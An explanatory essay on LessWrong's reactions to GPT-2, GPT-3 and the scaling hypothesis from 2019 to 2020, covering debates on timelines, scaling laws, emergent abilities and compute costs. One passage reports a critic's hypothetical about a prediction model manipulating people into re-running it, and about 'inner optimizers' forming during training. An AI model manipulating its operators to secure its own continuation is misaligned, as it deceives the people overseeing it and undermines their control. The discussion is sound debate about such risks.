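# How LessWrong reacted to GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis, 2019–2020

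## What GPT-2 was, and how LessWrong received it in 2019

LessWrong is an online forum where members write and discuss long posts about reasoning, decision-making and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded it in 2009. Members vote on one another's posts and comments, and many write under pseudonyms. Most belong to a loose circle known as the rationalist community. In a review, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called *The AI Does Not Hate You*, by the journalist Tom Chivers, the first book-length examination of that community. Many members expected AI to become both very capable and dangerous but disagreed about when, so a surprising new system raised the question of how soon that would happen.

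The system that surprised them in February 2019 was a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Given "She poured the tea into a", such a program assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could follow, with "cup" near the top. Its developers run it over a large body of text and, at each position, adjust its parameters (the adjustable numbers in its neural network) so that the piece that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of N pieces, x₁ to x_N, they are pushing down the average loss:

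L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A model that gave every actual next piece a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. To generate text, the program takes a prompt, draws a next piece from the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats.

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had voted up. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. In the accompanying paper, Radford and colleagues (2019) described existing systems as "narrow experts" and wanted to move toward more general ones.

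OpenAI tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and humans score above 92%. On question answering, summarization and translation, it did much worse than specialized systems. OpenAI expected those scores to rise with more computing power and data. Much of the argument on LessWrong over the next two years was about whether that expectation was right and how far scaling could go.

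Most readers, though, reacted to the writing. For the best-known sample, OpenAI's staff supplied two sentences about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote Andean valley. GPT-2 continued in the style of a science press release, quoting a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and ending with a remark about DNA tests. The blog post *GPT-2: what does it mean?* (2019) reproduces the full text with OpenAI's label, "10 tries".

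### Did it bring AGI closer?

The next day the LessWrong member jimrandomh asked whether GPT-2 should change people's AI timelines, their forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work a human can. The member orthonormal answered that GPT-2 changed little for the coming year but mattered more over a longer period, because a single new trick for reasoning, combined with a great deal of computing power, might now be enough. Orthonormal was treating fluent prose and reasoning as separate achievements, and counted only the first as done. On this view, timelines are hard to forecast because they depend on an invention whose date nobody can predict. Orthonormal revised the view in 2020.

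Another member, Darmani, distrusted the demonstration because developers choose what to show, and systems tend to do worse when outsiders choose the inputs. OpenAI had disclosed that its staff picked the samples by hand, though it believed them "not too unrepresentative". It said about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and warned of poor results on technical or esoteric material. Outsiders couldn't check this because they could download only a version with 117 million parameters, about a thirteenth of the full size. Darmani's caution was fair in February 2019, though a success rate of one half on familiar subjects, if accurate, is hard to dismiss as a staged demo.

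A third member, avturchin, suggested that much human thought may also consist of producing plausible continuations, in which case a machine that continues text plausibly is further along than it looks.

### Alexander and Constantin

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex shared many readers with LessWrong, made the fullest case for avturchin's suggestion in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019). The post began with a neuroscience theory that the brain is a prediction machine, constantly guessing its next sensory input and building a model of the world as it does so. GPT-2 was doing something similar with words. Its stories had the right setting and genre but muddled details. In a battle scene from Middle-earth, characters came and went without reason, and the number of magic rings kept changing. Alexander compared this to dreaming, when the brain keeps predicting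 without correction from the senses. The simplest explanation the post considered was that weak prediction machines produce this kind of output, whether they are sleeping brains or the best AI of 2019.

A machine learning researcher objected that GPT-2 merely matched patterns and recombined text from the internet. In *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (2019), Alexander replied that people do the same, only better. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence word for word, a more careful one rearranges it, and the most careful understands the idea well enough to put it in any words, which nobody would call plagiarism. Alexander saw no sharp line between these cases. As evidence, he pointed to abilities GPT-2 had learned without being taught, such as counting from one to five or matching a name to its acronym. In his view, reason is another such ability, and later systems could acquire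 it the same way.

Alexander also offered a thought experiment. He imagined giving the prompt "P ≠ NP", a famous conjecture in computer science, to a text predictor with near-infinite data and computing power. Its data would contain many proofs, and the simplest model that predicts the next step of any proof well is probably one that mirrors the structure of mathematics, or the minds of mathematicians. So the predictor would write out a proof, one likely step after another, and would still be a pattern-matcher. This is a good argument against dismissing a system as "merely" a pattern-matcher, but it is a poor guide to timelines because "near-infinite" leaves open how much data and computing power the task would take.

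Sarah Constantin, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), read the same samples and drew a distinction that Alexander had erased. She found that the unicorn story passes for a real press release when skimmed but is incoherent when read carefully. The prompt doesn't mention extra horns, and GPT-2's first sentence names the animals after "their distinctive horn", but its second calls them "four-horned". The story later suggests that unicorns originated when a human met a unicorn, though unicorns would already have had to exist. Another sample wrongly gives the size of a human brain as about one and a half cubic centimeters. Constantin wrote that OpenAI had built something able to "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot". The Turing test is the challenge of passing for human in conversation.

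Constantin learned something about readers as well as machines from this. Writing fluently did not require the ability to tell whether an argument makes sense. Machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition, but effortful attention and explicit reasoning were "generally beyond ML's current capabilities". In replies to readers, Constantin said that arithmetic and following chains of argument were core to what sets humans apart from almost all other mammals.

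The evidence for the claim about readers was thin. It consisted of Constantin's own experience of skimming and a few acquaintances who found nothing wrong in the samples even when asked to look. A LessWrong commenter wanted proper data. The forum's moderators later posted *User GPT2 has a warning for violating frontpage commenting*, an apparently joking reprimand to an account named GPT2 for low-quality comments. One reader, unsure whether a program or a person was behind the account, proposed a reverse Turing test, in which a human tries to imitate a bot convincingly.

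Alexander's and Constantin's essays have more in common than their titles suggest. Alexander listed GPT-2's blunders as frankly as Constantin did, and Constantin accepted that a lot of ordinary human talk is loose association. They disagreed about whether reasoning is more of the same process or something else. One LessWrong commenter asked Constantin directly whether the missing ability was only a matter of scale. Constantin's word "current" left that possibility open, and reading GPT-2's samples closely could not have settled the question.

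Small tests showed how easily an impressive sample could mislead. Constantin had praised GPT-2's continuations of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* for sounding like Ginsberg. The LessWrong post *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2* traced the repeated "Moloch" formula in such continuations to a copy of the poem in the small public model's training data, though a reader would naturally assume the model had picked it up from the prompt. In the other experiment, the model was given twenty answered questions of the form "Is a … good?", with nouns such as "grace" or "corruption", but could not answer one more. A failure by the 117-million-parameter version is weak evidence about the full model, but the *Howl* result applies to any sample that resembles a famous text.

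### The withheld model

Constantin found it alarming that cheap machine text could fool anyone who was not concentrating, and OpenAI gave much the same reason for withholding the full model. OpenAI listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and phishing among the likely misuses. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many would and to gain time for debate. In May 2019 it adopted what it called staged release, so that people could study each size of the model before the next came out. It published a 345-million-parameter version and shared the larger ones with selected partners.

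In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tested the policy by announcing that he had built his own version of the full model and meant to publish it. He then decided not to. He reasoned that someone would one day build a very dangerous system and that researchers needed a habit of restraint before then, though he still did not think GPT-2 itself was very dangerous. LessWrong members discussed his explanation, which fitted a concern many of them already had about how laboratories would behave with stronger systems. They also discussed whether work like GPT-2 could help safety at all. A commenter on *Two small experiments on GPT-2* argued for judging each advance on its merits, whether or not it came from people who called themselves safety researchers.

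OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. OpenAI reported that people found the model's text convincing, that a detection program caught about 95% of it, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The February warning looks overdone as a forecast of harm from GPT-2. Leahy's argument was about later models, so it does not depend on whether that forecast was right.

### An imitation safety researcher, and the median of five numbers

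Some members worried about misuse, but another, Gurkenglas, saw a possible way to make AI safe. In *Implications of GPT-2*, Gurkenglas proposed having a future version of the model write one side of a conversation while a human judge wrote the other. If the judge could not tell the model from a person, the model could be used to imitate many AI safety researchers working on the safety problem. Gurkenglas had in mind an arrangement called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. Running each copy would take far less computation than training the model.

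The proposal rests on the claim that, because some internet text is intelligent, a model that predicts such text well has to produce intelligent continuations when the speaker is intelligent. A commenter on the experiments post pointed out that a stronger GPT-2, asked to complete "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is", would produce what an average internet user might write. The proposal therefore depends on whether a prompt can steer the model toward writing like an expert. One participant in the thread suggested introducing the text as a conversation between two people rather than as a Turing test, because transcripts of Turing tests mostly record chatbots. Another suggested developing a theory of which prompts are useful and safe.

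A longer dispute was about whether the model could have hidden goals. Gurkenglas had called it a source of superintelligence that is not automatically a "utility maximizer", a system that picks actions for their effect on the world. A critic imagined that training might still produce a system that seeks a perfect prediction score, and that such a system might write text that manipulates people into running it again in easy conditions. The reply was that training rewards only the accuracy of the immediate prediction, that there is no score after training, and that nothing makes the model prefer to be run. The critic finally restated the worry as being about "inner optimizers", goal-seeking processes that arise unintentionally inside a network during training. Both sides had agreed from the start to set that possibility aside, so the exchange clarified the danger but did not assess how large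 it was.

The critic also doubted that GPT-2 could reason at all, and first proposed testing whether it could complete a sorted version of [3,1,2,2]. Someone tried the small public model and got lists "somewhat more sorted than not". The critic then noticed that a model could get the order right from frequency alone, since web pages probably contain "2,3" more often than "3,2". The replacement test was to complete "The median number in the list [9,2,1,6,8] is", where the correct answer is 6. The critic predicted that GPT-2 would fail at least one time in five over repeated trials with random small integers.

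One participant answered that GPT-2 draws its next word at random from its predicted probabilities, so it would still miss three times in ten if it gave the right number a probability of 70%. Always taking the most probable word would remove those misses. Another participant accused the critic of moving the goalposts and cited work at the AI company DeepMind, where networks of the same type, trained on written mathematics problems, solved them well above chance. Well over a year after GPT-2's release, someone added that its successor, GPT-3, could do arithmetic with no arithmetic training. The thread then turned to whether sums with new numbers are new problems or old ones with different labels. The critic held that "X+1=2" and "Y+1=2" are the same problem, while "1+1=" and "1+2=" are different ones.

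By that definition, GPT-3's arithmetic counts against the general suspicion that a next-word predictor can do formal problems only if it has been trained on them. DeepMind's result does not, because its networks had practised on mathematics. Neither result tests the critic's prediction, which was about GPT-2 and medians, and nobody in the thread reported running that test on the full model. The nearest evidence supports the critic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, tried similar questions on GPT-2 for *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. GPT-2 answered that adding a trophy to two on a table made five, and that four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus had made himself.

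### What GPT-2 showed about language

Marcus had been criticizing GPT-2 since 2019, and in January 2020 LessWrong readers discussed a reply by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The reply used Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* to argue against him. In the book, Marcus had examined neural networks meant to learn the English past tense. A child who has learned the rule says "eated", but the networks produced blends such as "ated". Marcus concluded that networks needed more built-in structure, and added that a system could manipulate symbols without appearing to. nostalgebraist agreed with all of this, and saw the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, as such an improvement in structure. It produced grammatical, stylish prose that no program of 2001 could approach. After about six hours of further training on a dozen books by Vladimir Nabokov, GPT-2 wrote passages that nostalgebraist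 thought would have been good coming from Nabokov.

In September 2019 Marcus had nonetheless written that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, has no direct way of handling compositionality, the building of complex expressions out of simpler parts. nostalgebraist replied that either GPT-2 has compositionality, however little its design resembles a grammar, or compositionality isn't necessary for writing as well as GPT-2 does, and that linguists learn something important in either case.

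The dilemma is sound for syntax but weaker for meaning, as a commenter showed by asking GPT-2 about dogs. It wrote that a dog has as many legs as a man but fewer than a gorilla. nostalgebraist conceded that if compositionality means how phrases relate to the things they describe, a program that sees only words does not display it. This was consistent with the essay, in which nostalgebraist had written that GPT-2 knows nothing about the world and that it was remarkable how much of language could be acquired without such knowledge. About a year later, nostalgebraist still liked the essay but thought it left readers with some importantly wrong impressions.

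In the comments, one reader predicted that within two years an AI system trained on the whole of mathematics would write things that mathematicians found interesting. Another replied that GPT-2 could only remix its training data and that originality was "not in the architecture". In 2026 the first reader claimed to have been right, citing a paper in which GPT-5.4 Pro had helped to prove a theorem. The prediction was right about what AI would be able to do, but the cited paper came about four years after the deadline.

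Marcus argued that prediction is different from understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus objected that people constantly understand sentences they did not predict, and that understanding a story means keeping track of who did what to whom. GPT-2's answers also changed between attempts. Given the same description of a man from Delphi, in Greece, it answered that he spoke Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". Random sampling explains some of that variation, though the answers of a model that strongly favored the right one would vary much less. Marcus took the failures, after so much data and computation, as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches, but OpenAI kept the same approach and built a model more than a hundred times larger.

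## The dispute over the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI described that larger model, GPT-3, on 28 May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and nearly the same design. OpenAI trained it mostly on web pages, which came to 570 gigabytes of text after filtering. Training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

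The larger change was in the testing method. Researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for a particular task by training it further on examples of that task, often thousands. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters. A prompt asking for the capital of Brazil, for instance, might begin with answered questions about the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania. They called this method few-shot learning, or zero-shot when the prompt contained no examples.

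The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper. Its meta-reviewer noted that GPT-3 did worse than the best existing systems on most tasks, but found it novel that one model could do so many different tasks. Given 50 solved examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and more than 80% of three-digit ones. On analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, it scored 65.2%, compared with 57% for the average applicant.

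OpenAI had grounds for expecting a bigger model to predict text better. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which they trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss of each. They found that when data and training time are not the bottleneck, the loss L falls with the number of parameters N according to a simple formula:

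L(N) ∝ N^−0.076

Under the scaling law, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and 117^−0.076 ≈ 0.70, so the law predicts a loss about 30% lower. But the law covers only prediction error, so nobody could use it to tell at what loss a model starts to add correctly or distinguish two senses of a word, which was what LessWrong users mostly argued about.

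### "A disappointing paper"

Within days nostalgebraist (2020), who had defended GPT-2 against Marcus and still admired it, posted *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The first complaint was that GPT-3 continued a known trend. Since GPT-2, other groups had built models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, any of which could equally have been called "GPT-3". GPT-2 had shown what much larger models could do when few people knew it, but since everyone now knew, nostalgebraist called repeating the demonstration at a larger scale "the furthest thing from a fundamental advance".

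nostalgebraist also doubted that the model was learning much from its prompts. One figure plotted the score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against the number of examples in the prompt. The score rose between zero examples and one, then stayed nearly flat. If the model were picking up the task as it read, more examples should have kept helping. nostalgebraist had at first missed another figure, in which extra examples helped larger models more than smaller ones. It was more impressive, nostalgebraist conceded, but not enough to change the verdict.

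The arithmetic tests seemed badly designed for studying few-shot learning. Anyone who can add needs very few examples to recognize the task, so a fiftieth example could hardly teach anything new. nostalgebraist considered two explanations for the scores. GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, in which case the examples merely prompted it to use that ability. Or it might be able to learn any formal system from examples, which would be astonishing for a language model. In the comments, nostalgebraist proposed testing this by giving the model invented arithmetics in which the symbols have unusual meanings and seeing whether it did about as well.

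Brown and colleagues had checked whether GPT-3 had simply memorized the sums. They searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of GPT-3's wrong answers looked like a failure to carry a 1. This makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was recalling memorized sums, but it fits either of nostalgebraist's explanations. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues ran a version of the proposed test by asking GPT-4 and other models to add in bases other than ten. The models did better than chance but much worse than in base ten, so they had some general skill at addition, but much of their skill was specific to base ten.

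nostalgebraist's last complaint was that OpenAI had neglected its most interesting experiment. The researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who "started doing these crazy farduddles". Linguists give children similar tests, and earlier language models had struggled with them. The researchers tried six such words, reported six successes and moved on. A model that succeeds only 61% of the time would still get six out of six about one time in twenty, so nostalgebraist was right to want a larger sample.

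### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern read the same paper as one of the most important results in the history of AI. Gwern's first commentary appeared in the newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and grew into a long essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Gwern has since revised. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger versions on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. On this view, a powerful network is a weak one scaled up, much as a human brain resembles a scaled-up primate brain, and general intelligence would need no further major ideas.

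One reason was a pattern that Gwern called the blessings of scale. Problems in language, image recognition, game playing and robotics that had seemed to need clever new designs went away when researchers made simple networks much bigger. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels but did worse on new ones, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones.

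Gwern's tentative explanation was that a large network contains a vast number of smaller models that compete to predict the data. Those that memorize learn fastest. They win when there is little data, because a table of tens of thousands of sums takes no more room than a general procedure for adding. But the internet contains far more sums, and a table of them all would be enormous, so with enough data the simplest model that predicts them well is one that adds. In the same way, text that keeps switching between tasks would favor a model that can work out a new task from its context.

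The other main reason concerned what is left to learn once a model predicts text fairly well. Gwern measured this in bits per character, where a lower number means better prediction. Random guessing scores 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers the figure to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7. The remaining improvements lower the figure only slightly but are hard to achieve. In a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, a model that always predicts "she" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive, or of who is plotting against whom at a dinner, lowers the figure even less. Gwern concluded that the last fractions of a bit require reasoning, and that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand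 what it was reading.

Gwern admitted that this argument had long felt like a magic trick. It shows what perfect prediction would require, but training might never achieve it. There might be too little text in the world, the networks might have to be impossibly large, or they might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. Gwern took GPT-3 as evidence that these obstacles had not yet stopped progress, since its loss was still falling along the predicted curve.

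Gwern was right about the direction of the change in loss but overstated its size. Gwern wrote in the essay that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. In nats, the loss fell from 2.3 to 1.73, or about a quarter, which is close to what Kaplan's law predicts. Gwern claimed less about abilities. Gwern answered "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted in numbers that these abilities would appear at this size, and knew of nobody who could say what the next reduction in loss would bring.

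Gwern had not foreseen GPT-3 either. Gwern became interested in AI in 2004 and was highly skeptical of scaling at the time. Even shortly before the paper came out, Gwern expected a model of about 100 billion parameters and suspected, based on the models built since GPT-2, that returns were already diminishing. "I was wrong and they were right", Gwern wrote of the scaling hypothesis's early advocates.

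Gwern thought money was part of the reason so few experts had been among them. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million, a shocking sum in academic machine learning though a trivial one for a government or a large company, and researchers preferred ideas they could afford to test. Experts also tended to treat the flaws of current systems as permanent. Those who best understood how a system worked were inclined to call it "just" multiplication, a habit the roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed in the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue. Gwern's harshest charge was that experts had predicted failure without giving numbers that could prove them wrong, and had learned nothing when the systems did not fail. This may explain why the experts were wrong about GPT-3, but it is not evidence that the next model would also improve.

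### Flat curves or sudden jumps

The most upvoted reply to nostalgebraist on LessWrong came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied AI forecasting. Kokotajlo argued that with GPT-2, OpenAI had predicted that scaling up the same design would produce more impressive and more general abilities, and that it had now confirmed the prediction. nostalgebraist agreed that GPT-3 confirmed a familiar prediction that nobody had tested at that size, but the two disagreed about how much that confirmation mattered. Another commenter, who admitted to having expected some hidden catch, went from 60% to 90% confident that language models could be scaled up.

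In the most technical exchange, nostalgebraist and a member called dxu argued over the graphs in the paper's appendix, which plot the score on each task for eight model sizes.

| Task | How nostalgebraist read the graph | How dxu read it |
|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word mean the same thing in two sentences? | Mostly flat, and unlikely to catch up with fine-tuned models | Might still improve suddenly in a larger model |
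| ANLI: does one text follow from another? | Mostly flat | In the third round, noise up to 13 billion parameters, then a jump |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | Too noisy to judge | Flat from 2.6 to 13 billion, then a jump |
| CB: is the writer committed to a claim? | Too noisy to judge | Noise up to 13 billion, then a jump |
| Arithmetic | Appears only at very large sizes, and unevenly | Mostly flat up to 6.7 billion, then rapid improvement |

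nostalgebraist expected a general reasoner to improve on everything as its loss fell. Since GPT-3 had improved on some tasks and stalled on others, few-shot learning did not look like a route to human-level performance. dxu drew the opposite lesson. If abilities arrive abruptly, like water freezing, then a flat line shows only that a model has not yet reached the right size, and several tasks that had defeated the smaller models had just given way. nostalgebraist found the idea of a phase change fair, went back to the graphs, and decided that most of the jumps were the kind of bouncing around that comes from too little data.

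That explanation is plausible for CB, whose development set has fewer than 60 questions, so chance can easily move a score by six or seven points. It is a poor explanation for BoolQ, which has more than 3,000 questions, and it fails for arithmetic. On two-digit addition, models of up to 6.7 billion parameters scored below 20%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored above 50%, and GPT-3 scored 100%. But dxu's position also had a weakness, because if any flat line may be about to turn upward, no flat line can count against scaling unless someone says in advance where the turn should come.

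dxu pressed a similar point against nostalgebraist: what would you have predicted for a model of 175 billion parameters? nostalgebraist answered that existing trends would continue and that fine-tuned models would stay ahead on most tasks. dxu thought this too vague to be wrong, and suspected hindsight in anyone who found the results unsurprising.

Gwern was much less constructive in the thread. Gwern dismissed the post as complaints about missing graphs and about tests that nostalgebraist found dull, and compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", academic slang for an unreasonable referee. nostalgebraist replied by asking what the main significance of the paper was. Another of Gwern's comments ended with a score of −20. Despite the hostility, they agreed on a good deal. Both thought that standard benchmarks missed what was interesting about GPT-3, but Gwern blamed the benchmarks, while nostalgebraist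 blamed OpenAI for building its paper around them.

### What larger models did

WiC provided the clearest test. GPT-3 had scored 49.4% on it, no better than chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) included WiC among its examples of abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, did better than chance. dxu had been right that the flat line could turn upward. But PaLM's few-shot score on WiC was still well below that of fine-tuned models, a gap that nostalgebraist had expected to last.

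Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo questioned whether such jumps are real in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 59%, with most of the rise near the end. When the researchers rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic to give credit for nearly correct answers, scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large benchmark, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

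This weakens dxu's comparison with freezing water, at least for arithmetic, but it does not help nostalgebraist much, because if smaller models were improving steadily while their scores stayed flat, a flat score is weak evidence that scaling has stopped working. The choice of scoring rule also does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

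### Access to the model, and second thoughts

Until June 2020 people outside OpenAI had only the paper's graphs and samples to go on. Scott Alexander's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), published on 10 June, summarized questions that others had raised, especially Gwern and nostalgebraist, whom Alexander broadly trusted on AI. OpenAI then gave invited users access to the model through an online service, its API, which let them write their own prompts.

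By July they were sharing striking demonstrations. These had the same flaw as the unicorn story, since people share the outputs that work. The programmer Max Woolf was one of the few to give a success rate, which Willison (2020) quoted on a blog. Woolf found 30–40% of GPT-3's joke tweets usable, up from 5–10% with GPT-2. He called this a massive improvement but still far too unreliable for a commercial product.

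Access also showed that the paper's scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC by writing a better prompt, without fine-tuning. Part of the flat line on WiC was therefore due to OpenAI's prompt. Because a poor prompt can make a model fail at something it is able to do, the paper's scores were closer to a lower limit on GPT-3's abilities than to a measurement of them.

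In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist judged that it had held up well. nostalgebraist still thought that describing few-shot learning as "meta-learning", or learning to learn, had caused a lot of confusion, and that most of the paper's effort had gone into matching what BERT, a much smaller Google model from 2018, could already do with fine-tuning. nostalgebraist withdrew the complaint about the name and the remark that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable in 2020, conceding that it had been worth finding out what happens at such a size, even if the answer was nothing new. nostalgebraist had also assumed that large models are basically like small ones, and later realized that many people disputed this.

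nostalgebraist's most important admission was about the usefulness of few-shot prompting, where later events most plainly contradicted the original post. nostalgebraist had assumed that prompting was a way to study the model and that nobody would rely on it in practice, because a few days spent preparing data for fine-tuning would always give better results. "The release of the API (some time after this post) blindsided me", nostalgebraist wrote. Prompting has since become the ordinary way to use a language model, though developers first fine-tune their models to follow instructions.

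In May 2022 Gwern also recalled, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that the paper had met with "much scoffing" and that the view in nostalgebraist's title "was the consensus". The votes on LessWrong are evidence against this. The top comment disagreed with the post, dxu's main rebuttal scored +23, and a reader who thought the post deserved better noticed that it had drawn unusually many downvotes for something by nostalgebraist. Gwern may have had machine learning researchers in mind, but they were divided too, at least by the time they reviewed the paper. One NeurIPS reviewer called it "seminal", and in December 2020 NeurIPS gave it a best-paper award, whose criteria included whether the work was "creative and unexpected". Both judgments came after the first reactions Gwern was describing, so they cannot show what most researchers thought in May 2020.

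## "Are we in an AI overhang?" and its forecast

Gwern thought academic researchers had neglected scaling partly because they couldn't afford it. Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, pointed out that large technology companies could. He posted *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong on 27 July 2020, in response to a post by orthonormal. Jones described an overhang as a period when people can already build transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) but nobody has realized it. When somebody finally tries, the result is far more capable than anyone expected.

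Jones feared that this period had already begun, and predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". The forecast made two claims that need separate tests, one about what companies could afford and the other about how soon they would act.

### What a larger model would have cost

Jones started from an estimate that GPT-3's computing had cost $5 million, and guessed that labor added another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and a similar amount on capital investment. Jones rounded the total for all three to $100 billion, so a billion-dollar language model would take about 1% of it. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones considered much further from market.

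Jones estimated the price of one petaflop/s-day to see how far such sums would go. The $5 million figure assumed Nvidia V100 chips that cost $10,000 each and did 30 trillion operations per second. About 33 of them, costing $333,000, would reach one petaflop/s, which comes to roughly $1,000 a day when spread over a year. A gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, cost $1,000 and could in principle do 125 trillion operations per second. Eight of those would reach one petaflop/s for $8,000, or about $22 a day, which Jones rounded up to $25.

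GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. At Jones's two prices, a run 100 times as large would cost between $9 million and $364 million, and a run 1,000 times as large between $91 million and $3.6 billion. Jones's estimate for the larger run, $1 billion, is within that range, but Jones mistakenly equated 1,000 times GPT-3 with a million petaflop/s-days instead of 3.64 million.

The lower price is hard to believe. It covers only the card and assumes the card runs at full speed all year, and at that price GPT-3 itself would have cost $91,000. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks ruled out such efficiency, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. But the argument doesn't depend on the lower price, because even $3.6 billion was less than 4% of what the three companies spent in a year.

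Running the model would cost far less than training it. Jones estimated that GPT-3 could write 500 pages for a dollar, and that a model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 a page. Gwern called this gap the "neural net overhang" and found it alarming, because any company with enough chips to train a powerful model could then use them to run thousands of copies. One reader found the gap reassuring, since it seemed to mean that such a model couldn't quickly retrain itself. Gwern replied that it could, because teaching a trained model a new task is much faster than the original training, and GPT-3 needed only examples in a prompt. Developers could also compress a trained model into smaller, faster versions.

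Jones was less convincing on why companies would want to pay. The post called GPT-3 the first AI system with "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value". When a reader asked for a source, others pointed to a collection of demonstrations and OpenAI's website, and speculated about uses in marketing, comedy writing and legal advice.

### What else might have stopped it

Jones also considered obstacles that money might not remove, but a shortage of text did not seem to be one. Jones assumed that training data should grow with the square root of compute, so a training run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The world's 130 million books alone hold more than 10 trillion words.

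Chips were a bigger problem. GPT-3 had used about 500 chip-years, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers. If several companies each wanted 100 times as many, they could exhaust the supply, and Nvidia would struggle to raise production within months. Networking 500,000 chips was also very different from networking 500. Jones thought engineers could design around the difficulty but might need more than a few months to check that their designs worked.

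Another limit was context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3. The standard design compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons, and reading a whole novel seemed out of reach. Jones saw many plausible fixes, though again they might not arrive within months. Lastly, competition might push profits toward zero, because a trained model lacks the legal protection a new drug has. Jones doubted this would matter much while so much human work was left to automate.

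So Jones had already given three reasons (chips, networking and context length) to doubt that the larger projects were only months away.

A more fundamental doubt came from the scaling law itself. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their formulas would contradict each other if extended far enough. With compute C, they expected the loss to fall as

L ∝ C^−0.050

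But the amount of data also limits how low the loss can go. In the training recipe they recommended, data grew so slowly that this limit fell only as

L ∝ C^−0.03

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, the first formula would predict a lower loss than the data allowed. They expected the scaling law to fail at or before that point, and conjectured that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

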